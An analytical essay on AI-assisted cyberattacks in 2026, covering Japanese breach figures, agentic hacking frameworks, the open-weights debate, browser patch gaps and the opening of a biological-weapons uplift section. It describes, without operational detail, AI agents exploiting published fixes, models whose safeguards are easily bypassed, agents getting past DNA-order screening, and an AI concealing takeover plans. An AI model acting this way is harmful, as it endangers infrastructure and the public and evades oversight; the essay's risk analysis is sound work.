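On October 23, the mathematician Häggström (2026) wrote in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* that the flaws had led to a surge in hacking and that the past few days were probably the worst ever for cybersecurity. Major news outlets were telling people how to protect themselves. A week later Lambert was calmer, saying that the people who respond to cyberattacks were strained but that the chaos had so far been confined to those running large digital products. The cryptocurrency exchange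 Binance had just had a major security incident, but Lambert doesn't treat it as strong evidence of a new kind of harm, because hackers have been robbing that industry for years. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that by late November US policymakers were worried about outages that seemed to come partly from the mass installation of fixes for flaws that AI had found.

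Some of the autumn's famous attacks may not have involved AI. On October 11 hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that AI agents may have helped them. Lawson (2026) points out in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* that the page Marcus linked to doesn't mention AI agents, and that experts who spoke to Politico thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet.

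On November 3 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His evidence was mainly the number of flaws that developers were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). By then the FBI had also warned about hackers using an AI tool called Artex to automate attacks on energy, manufacturing and telecom companies, according to a report that Johnson cites.

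The two NCSC statements look inconsistent, since a rise that began in September was well under way by November 3. The discrepancy may arise because victims take time to notice and report an attack. The statements may also be about different things, as the first compared exploitation with the large number of newly found flaws, while the second was about attacks on old weaknesses. Finally, AI-assisted attacks could rise while total attacks stay the same, if hackers who used to work by hand switch to agents.

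### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. From April 1 to October 16 they reported 2,094 cases of unauthorized access, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives monthly counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

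| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

In early October, companies were filing reports about nine times as often as in the spring. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on October 12 that members of Japan's ruling party had spoken of "a state of emergency in cyber space".

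One attack can produce several reports, however. When somebody breaks into a contractor that holds another company's customer data, both companies may report the breach. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on November 13 on KARTE, a service that distributes information for businesses, caused leaks affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed its own report, that one attack would add more to the count than all the reports from April to mid-October. The same article cites a private survey in which breaches at cloud service providers rose from fewer than ten a month before the autumn to 52 in November. Some of October's jump may therefore come from a few attacks on suppliers with many clients.

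Reporting habits may have changed too. In early October, 24% of reports didn't say how many people were affected, compared with 6% in the spring, which would fit companies reporting sooner, before they knew. But reporting a few days earlier can't explain a ninefold rise. Publicity might explain more of it, if frightened companies checked their systems and found intrusions they would otherwise have missed. The figures are preliminary and leave out banks and telecom companies, which report to other authorities.

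Even if every extra report was a separate attack, the figures wouldn't show what the attackers used. The Commission doesn't mention AI, and *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve it. The number of reports was already rising in July, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The big jump came about five weeks after the release. Attackers may have needed that time to set up their tools, but one large campaign using any model would explain the jump equally well.

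### Old weaknesses and faster attackers

The attacks the NCSC described on November 24 relied on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack step by step. Their developers built them for red teaming, in which an organization hires people to attack its own systems and find weaknesses. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

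The NCSC says that attackers with these frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people without them, learn from each failure immediately, and can operate cheaply at scale. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the hacker simply named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organization's software handled database queries.

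The weaknesses were not new. According to the NCSC, the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

In the earlier hazard formula, AI mainly raised the number of attempts per attacker, while each attempt's chance of success depended on how well the victims had maintained their systems. Defenders have known for years what to do, yet Horne said that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades. If organizations keep neglecting the basics, a preventable harm can last as long as one that nobody knows how to prevent. More attacks should make neglect more expensive, and the British government plans to consult on making technology companies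 liable for breaches that insecure products cause.

The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and it expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* includes an earlier NCSC projection that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, as they already did in autumn 2026.

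The agency is less clear about who will benefit in the end. Its annual review says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable. Both views could be right. Britain is putting £60 million into the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents, but an advantage that depends on investment will reach well-funded organizations first.

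### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert cites the period after GLM-5.3's release to argue that the fear of open weights was exaggerated. Lambert argues that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". Lambert would have expected more cyberattacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a sudden change in the level of risk. The evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and little seemed to have happened. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates this argument to October 6, 39 days after the weights came out.

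Lambert's second essay, from October 30, collects the April warnings that this argument was meant to answer. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe effects on economies, public safety and national security. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", with attackers finding new exploits for essentially all the world's software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's prediction more reasonable than the other two warnings. Lambert's own position in April had also been milder. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* describes the danger to computer systems as "far more tangible" than the hypothetical risks that people had attached to earlier models.

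After Black October, Lambert partly retreated. In the October 30 essay, Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and says "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software. Lambert also gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted an unstable period rather than a disaster. Lambert keeps one of the better points on that side of the debate, that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

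The argument of October 6 was weak even before the bad news. Thirty-nine days is a short time for attackers to build tools around a new model and for victims to notice the attacks. Victims also rarely know which model an attacker used. So a lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is roughly what one would expect whether the model was causing a lot of harm or very little.

A bigger problem is that GLM-5.3 came out in August and the imagined leak happens in April. In between, participants in Project Glasswing had found thousands of vulnerabilities, and many other defenders had gained access to better models. In April, software had more undiscovered vulnerabilities and defenders were less prepared. The aftermath of GLM-5.3 shows what happens when such a model becomes public after a five-month adaptation buffer, but Lambert used it to predict what would have happened without one.

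The NCSC's findings support Lambert here, though. If attackers were mostly exploiting old, well-known weaknesses, then the flaws that Glasswing's participants found and fixed made little difference to those attacks, and an earlier leak might not have led to many more attacks. The buffer would matter more for rarer attacks that depend on new flaws.

It is just as hard to show that open weights caused the rise. The NCSC blames "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", so closed models played a part too. The hacker who attacked 1,200 websites used both kinds. If governments had prevented the release of GLM-5.3, some attackers would have turned to resellers or older open models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says hackers have done well enough with older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to get past. If so, the important change may have been the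 spread of good frameworks, which made already public models much more useful to attackers. The NCSC had already forecast, in an assessment of the years to 2027, that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more intense.

Measuring the effect of open weights would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without them. No such comparison exists, because every country with an internet connection got GLM-5.3 on the same day. At most, the record supports the claim that wider access to several kinds of AI probably made cyberattacks more common. Lambert's description of an acceleration fits that record better than Wiblin's "disaster", although a ninefold increase in breach reports would be a very sharp acceleration if it reflects a similar increase in attacks.

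### Frequent harm and catastrophic hazard

None of this harm comes close to a catastrophe in the sense used here, and there were no AI-enabled catastrophes in autumn 2026. That is very weak evidence that the hazard is low. If the annual hazard were 10%, the chance of no catastrophe in the 99 days from August 28 to December 5 would still be 97%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 99.97%. These chances are so close that 99 days without a catastrophe barely help distinguish between the two hazards.

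Waiting through more quiet years would do little to rule out a small hazard. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an Axios report that AI companies expect a catastrophic cyberattack within 6 to 12 months and are rehearsing for it. Such an attack might cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Lawson replies that experts have been wrongly predicting a cyber-catastrophe for thirty years. Thirty quiet years are evidence against a high hazard, since at 10% a year there would be only a 4% chance of going that long without a catastrophe. But they can't rule out a hazard of 0.1% a year, because it would take about 3,000 quiet years to do that with 95% confidence. Most of the thirty years also passed before attackers had AI agents.

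Catastrophes are too rare to count, and counts of ordinary attacks can stand in for them only if the two rise together. In Japan, leaks affecting over a million people did become more common along with smaller ones. Reports of these large leaks rose about 13-fold, from about one every ten days between April and September to more than one a day in early October, while total reports rose 7.5-fold. This increase does not by itself show that catastrophes became more likely, because a catastrophe is more than a very large data breach.

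However, a breach that leaks ten million people's addresses brings nobody closer to causing mass deaths than one that leaks a thousand. Most of the attackers wanted money or information, and blackmailers usually need their victims to survive and pay. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. The group of people who might want to kill millions is much smaller than the group seeking money or information, and it could double without affecting the breach statistics.

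Frequent harm also gives people a chance to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* uses this point to distinguish criminal hacking from a takeover by superintelligent AI. An AI planning a takeover would try to avoid alarming anyone until it was ready, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. Criminals with open-weight models would do billions of dollars of damage, but the damage would be visible. This is a good reason to treat the two threats differently, and the autumn attacks support it to some extent, since they brought more money and people into defense. The argument is weaker when many systems share one weakness. A flaw in widely used software such as PHP could expose a large part of the web at once, and the first attack on that scale might come with little warning.

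The most relevant attacks are on power, water, hospitals and food supplies, because people can die when these stop working. The FBI's warning and the NCSC's projection both concern such targets. Even against these targets, a typical ransomware attack closes one company or hospital for days or weeks. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would probably have to disable many systems at once and keep them disabled despite attempts to repair them. The public record of autumn 2026 does not show whether anyone came close to doing this.

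### A surge or a floor

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that will do widespread damage but also clear the brush that makes such fires so dangerous. If Joyce is right, attacks will fall once organizations have fixed their old weaknesses or suffered attacks that exposed them.

New weaknesses keep appearing, though, so a surge in attacks can subside to a floor rather than to zero. Suppose that 100,000 organizations have a weakness that an agent can easily exploit. Each month, 10% of them fix it, and 2,000 others become vulnerable through new software or carelessness. The number of vulnerable organizations falls toward 20,000, where fixes and new weaknesses balance. After a year it is about 43,000, compared with 28,000 if no new weaknesses appeared. Attacks would probably drop by more than half in both cases,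 so someone looking only at the first year could easily think that the problem was going away. The difference is obvious after three years, when about 22,000 organizations are vulnerable in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

Several years of consistent intrusion counts would therefore be more useful than data from any single dramatic month. They would have to count each intrusion once, however many companies report it, and should also record how old the exploited weakness was. If old weaknesses are running out, their share of successful attacks should fall. If attackers then move on to new flaws and keep the total high, the overall threat has not subsided.

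An experiment could measure this more directly. The hacker with 1,200 targets got into about 8% of them. With permission from a similar group of companies, researchers could run the same framework and model every year to see whether the success rate falls, and repeat the test with the newest open-weight model. If the old model's rate fell to 2% while the newest one's stayed at 8%, defenders would be fixing the weaknesses that old models can find, while new models kept finding others. This would be the floor made of fading risks, where new dangers keep the total from falling as old ones shrink.

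It would also help to know how attackers got their models, which investigators can sometimes learn, as they did for the hacker who used DeepSeek and Claude. Attacks that depend on resold access aren't part of the floor, since developers can cut that access off. If developers shut down the main resellers and attacks dropped for good, open weights would matter less than they seem to. If attacks recovered within a few weeks because attackers had switched to downloaded models, the floor would be real, at least for ordinary cybercrime. Investigators could also check whether attacks increase after major open-weight releases or after new frameworks, since the two come out on different dates.

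To assess catastrophic hazard, investigators would need data on near misses: how many intrusions into power and water systems reach the controls of physical equipment, how many separate systems fail together, and how long operators take to restore them by hand.

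## Firefox and Chrome: whether faster defense can lower the floor

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines. During this time, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw and exploit it on machines that are still unpatched. The gap is especially visible in open-source software such as Firefox, whose developers often add a fix to the public code well before they ship the update that contains it.

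Attackers used to need experts and several weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's models shorten this time. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, finishing the first in under an hour. Mozilla released those fixes to users a median of 19 days after publishing them. But the tests covered only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and few people had access to Mythos Preview.

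### Six versions of Firefox

In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a harder test with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited money. They gave the model up to 48 hours to attack each Firefox version released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public on the day of that release.

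GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, in one case within 12 hours. Just by visiting the attacker's web page, a user could have exposed private files, saved passwords and enough information for the attacker to log in to some of their accounts. No company's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interfered, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on a realistic test environment and preliminary trials. Averaged over six versions, the total is nearly $18,000 per version. An attacker who paid the same set-up cost and then attacked every weekly update for a year would pay about $2,900 per version, and one who got the set-up from someone else would pay only the $1,000.

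The six successes were not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished flaw in addition to one from the patch gap. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. That should make similar attacks harder, so the success rate against later versions may be well below six out of six.

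Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. The failure suggests that Chrome was the harder target in autumn 2026, but it doesn't show whether faster updates or stronger protections were the reason.

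Ament and colleagues measured what attackers could do with $200,000, but not how many flaws defenders could have removed with the same money. Their experiment therefore couldn't settle how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between offense and defense, and they make no claim about it.

### More frequent updates

Both browsers have shortened the wait for fixes. Mozilla recently moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*) and has released a new version every two weeks since September 2026. TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Google is trying out twice-weekly security updates.

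The table gives a simple estimate of how much this can help. It shows the average number of days per flaw that an attacker has an exploit and users don't yet have the fix, assuming that a fix becomes public at a random moment between two updates, ships in the next one and reaches every user immediately.

| Time between updates | Attacker needs 2 days | Attacker needs 12 hours | Attacker needs 1 hour |
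|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 12.1 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| 7 days | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 days | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Moving from weekly to twice-weekly updates removes more than 80% of the exposure to an attacker who needs two days, but only half of the exposure to one who needs an hour. As attackers get faster, browser makers therefore have to keep speeding up their updates to stop exposure from rising, and they can't make the wait shorter than the time it takes to test a fix.

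Real exposure lasts longer, because many fixes wait in test versions before they ship and users put off restarting their browsers. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would close most of the gap for users who update at once, but not for anyone slower. Once an update is out, attackers can study it even if the source code is secret. Mythos Preview built full exploits from eight of 21 Windows fixes without the source code, for an average of about $2,000 each.

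### Found, fixed and installed

Early access to strong models has helped defenders most with finding flaws. The roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but does not give a total for how many they had fixed. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

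Anthropic reports that in its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 91% were real and 62% deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. For flaws of every severity, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes 1,596 reported and 97 fixed.

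In May, Anthropic could reasonably reply that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, but the backlog remained in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which about a tenth had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and its detailed ledger only 202. Even by the higher figure, maintainers would need more than 20 years to deal with the rest at their pace since May. Many findings will turn out to be minor or false, though. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 92% high or critical and maintainers only 51%.

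Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, but the figures come from Anthropic's own records. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already found it suspicious that almost nothing was patched, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic says the details would help attackers before users had installed the fixes. That is a good reason, but outsiders can't check most of the claims without them.

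Daybreak, OpenAI's program for defenders, has reported much larger numbers of fixes. *Daybreak* (2026) says its Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. It also says people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. These totals include findings of unstated severity, and most of the fixes were counted by an automatic check, so the totals don't show that Daybreak removed more danger than Glasswing.

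Companies can also fix their own code faster than volunteers can handle reports from strangers. Anthropic saw this when business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI now pays security experts to check findings and prepare fixes for open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a similar shift from finding flaws toward fixing them and deploying the fixes.

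| Program | Found | Fixed | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, May | Over 10,000, high or critical | No total published | No figure |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, May | 23,019 candidates | 97 | No figure |
| Anthropic's disclosure records, September | 26,153 candidates | 202 or 421 | No figure |
| Codex Security, June | No total published | Over 70,000 marked by people, over 500,000 by software | No figure |

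The last column matters most for the hazard, and the evidence for it comes from other sources. Microsoft's automatic service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Most companies are slower. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. It also describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. A company that takes the median time to patch would be exposed to such an attacker for about six weeks.

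Publishing a fix can put people who don't install it at greater risk, because attackers learn about a flaw they might never have found. Chrome's versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs. People who update benefit greatly, but anyone still using version 148 has a browser with more than a thousand publicly documented weaknesses. The total benefit of finding more flaws therefore depends on how many people install the fixes, and how soon.

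### When more effort on both sides helps defense

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model, software starts with N flaws. Attackers look for A of them and defenders for D, both at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if they find it and defenders don't, so the expected number of useful flaws is A × (N − D)/N when neither A nor D exceeds N. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers have nine useful flaws on average. If each side finds 50, they have 25. The average falls back to nine if each side finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100.

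The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula predicts.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

- An attack fails at any point that defenders have fully covered.
- With enough investment, defenders can cover every point.
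- With less investment, attackers can get through somewhere.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then when ten missiles face ten interceptors, one gets through on average. With a thousand of each, 100 get through. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill the whole sky with interceptors.

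Software meets the first condition only if defenders install their fixes. If they remove only a share c of the flaws they find, attackers are left with A × (1 − cD/N) useful flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Useful to attackers if defenders remove all they find | If they remove 80% | If they remove 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

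The later phase that favors defense never comes if defenders remove half or less of the vulnerabilities they find. By this measure, companies such as Mozilla, which can fix their own code and update it automatically, may already be able to benefit from better tools for both attackers and defenders, unlike companies that neglect their updates.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related objection about organizations with outdated security. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that defenders increase their investment, but some organizations may hardly invest at all, and then attackers gain an advantage from any investment they make.

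The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that software for detecting flaws also helps malicious users find them, and treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that whether policy and technology can move the balance toward defense matters more than which side has the advantage. That is sensible advice for choosing policies, but estimating a hazard floor also requires knowing how far the balance will move.

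### New code and old devices

The stock of flaws is finite only if programmers stop adding to it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defenders if tools can find most of the flaws in a system faster than new ones appear. AI could help both to remove existing flaws and to prevent new ones, because developers can scan code before they release it. If scanning catches 90% of new flaws, and defenders keep removing the same share of existing ones every month, the stock eventually settles at a tenth of its former level rather than at zero. If programmers then write twice as much code, the stock eventually doubles.

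Better models also find flaws that earlier models missed, which enlarges the stock that defenders need to fix. Mozilla's jump to 271 flaws suggests that Opus 4.6 had missed most of them. If a defender removes every flaw that GLM-5.3 can find in a piece of software, that software is safe from every copy of the model, however many people have downloaded it. But the defender has to search again when the next open-weight model comes out.

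Getting a stronger model first stops being an advantage once a field reaches its performance ceiling, the point at which better models no longer do the task better. Pilz and colleagues argue that the outcome then depends on whether the capability inherently favors offense or defense. Well-maintained software should do well at the ceiling, since attackers and defenders would both know every flaw and defenders could fix them all.

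Devices that nobody can update don't benefit from any of this. Xiao and colleagues point out that attacks on published flaws have so far hit hardest where patching is slow or awkward. Medical equipment, industrial controls and internet-connected appliances often have fixed maintenance schedules or software that only the manufacturer can change. Some can't go offline for an update because their owners have promised continuous service. Industrial controls also run power and water plants, the targets that matter most for catastrophic hazard.

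### What defenders can do with a head start

Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that governments can restrict the most advanced systems at any given time, because these need enormous computing clusters, but can't permanently restrict a fixed level of ability, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. They should therefore prepare during the delay before that ability becomes widespread.

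Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone the release of open equivalents, and researchers can predict dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. For hacking, preparation might include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA.

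How much a buffer helps depends on how quickly defenders can change the systems at risk. Suppose the buffer is six months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail in hacking. If defenders discover a flaw on the first day and can fix and update a system within two weeks, they finish more than five months before attackers get the capability. The full six months would allow 13 such cycles.

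Owners of a control device that nobody can patch might replace it every ten years. If they replace equal numbers every month and the new devices don't have the flaw, 5% of the devices will be safe when the six-month buffer ends. The other 95% will still be vulnerable, and the last of them will stay in use for another nine and a half years. On average, a device will be exposed for 4.5 years with the buffer and five years without it, a reduction of about a tenth.

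If defenders discover one such flaw every year, the average device has 4.5 flaws that attackers can exploit at any moment, even though each flaw eventually disappears. Replacing devices every five years would lower the average to two, while extending the buffer from six months to a year would lower it only to about four.

A company that takes 43 days to patch half its systems is somewhere in between. If it keeps patching half of the remaining systems every 43 days, and the fix is ready after two weeks, about 7% of its systems are still vulnerable after six months. The buffer is very useful to such a company, mainly because few attackers can quickly turn a published fix into an exploit while the buffer lasts. It therefore helps defenders to publish and install as many fixes as they can before the capability spreads. Most of Anthropic's open-source findings were not fixed in that time, since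 fewer than 3,000 of the 26,153 had reached maintainers when GLM-5.3 came out or soon after.

Toner warns that a buffer may be too short, and that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai has since shown how this can happen by training GLM-5.2's base model further to produce GLM-5.3.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of preparation. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it spreads. Society can make harmful use harder or riskier, make an attempt less likely to succeed, or limit the damage if it does. For attacks on infrastructure, the paper's examples include international agreements on prosecuting attackers, AI-assisted defense, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

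Bernardi and colleagues compare this to road safety in Britain, where speed limits and public campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths although people kept driving. The comparison is encouraging about hazards that change slowly, but less so about attackers, who look for new ways around a defense.

### Which defenses last

Holding back a model or its weights delays access to a capability, but the delay lowers the floor only to the extent that defenders use the time to change something.

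Installing a fix permanently removes one flaw from one machine, but the floor stays lower only if people keep finding and installing fixes as fast as new flaws appear. Similarly, frequent browser updates shorten the exposure from each future flaw, but exposure rises again if the developer stops releasing them or attackers speed up.

Preventing flaws is a more durable defense than patching them faster. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which rule out many common errors in how programs use memory. They also recommend protections, some built into the hardware, that block entire types of exploit. Stronger models then have fewer flaws to find. In the earlier model of fading risks, prevention reduces the size or number of new contributions to the floor, while faster patching only shortens how long each contribution lasts. Some hazard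 would remain, because attackers could still use other kinds of errors or stolen passwords, and an enormous amount of old code would need to be rewritten.

The slowest systems deserve most of the effort. If 95% of systems get a fix within two weeks and 5% get it only when their owners replace them, every ten years, then without a buffer the 5% account for about 87% of the total exposure to each flaw. Patching the fast systems in one week would reduce the total by 6%, while replacing the slow ones every five years would reduce it by 44%. Owners who can't afford new equipment can disconnect their old equipment from the internet, which also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

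Recovery plans don't depend on how good the attackers' models are. If the operator of a water system can run its pumps by hand, or has spare controllers ready to install, an attacker who gets in may disrupt the water supply for a day but not for a month. The next open-weight model doesn't make this protection obsolete, though the operator has to keep the spares and the trained staff.

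## Biological weapons: a hazard with physical obstacles

A single successful biological attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe, while even a serious cyberattack usually falls far short of one. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so the harm can keep growing long after the attacker has stopped. Sotos and Cooper had this case in mind in their models. But an attacker with an excellent AI model still has to make a physical agent and get it to people, which has been hard even for well-funded groups. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody.

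### Which steps spread with AI models

A biological attack requires knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and an effective release. Of these, knowledge is what AI models spread most directly. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever biological knowledge the model contains, along with its ability to plan and to find mistakes in written procedures.

A model can draft an order for DNA or equipment, but a company has to supply the materials. A model can only partly help with laboratory skill, because people learn much of it through practice and find it hard to put into words. It can explain a procedure or comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, but the user still has to do the work. The last step depends on how the pathogen behaves outside the laboratory and how well the population resists it, and nobody can fully predict either on a computer.

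Robots may let software replace some of the laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory trials, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Automation reduces the need for skill, but someone still has to own and stock the robot.

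Some invented figures show why the weakest step matters so much. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance that the release becomes a catastrophe. About one attempt in 4,000 then succeeds. A perfect adviser raises the first figure to 100%, which only doubles the overall chance of success. If the adviser also tripled the success rate in the laboratory, the overall chance would rise sixfold, to about one in 670. But if the attack needed knowledge so rare that only 1% of attempts would get it right, a perfect adviser would make success a hundred times more likely, even with no improvement in the laboratory. More people might also try if they thought they had good advice.

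### A trial with 153 novices

A tool's uplift is the extra success it brings compared with the tools people already had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory measurement of uplift in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

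For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks. Together the tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

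The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

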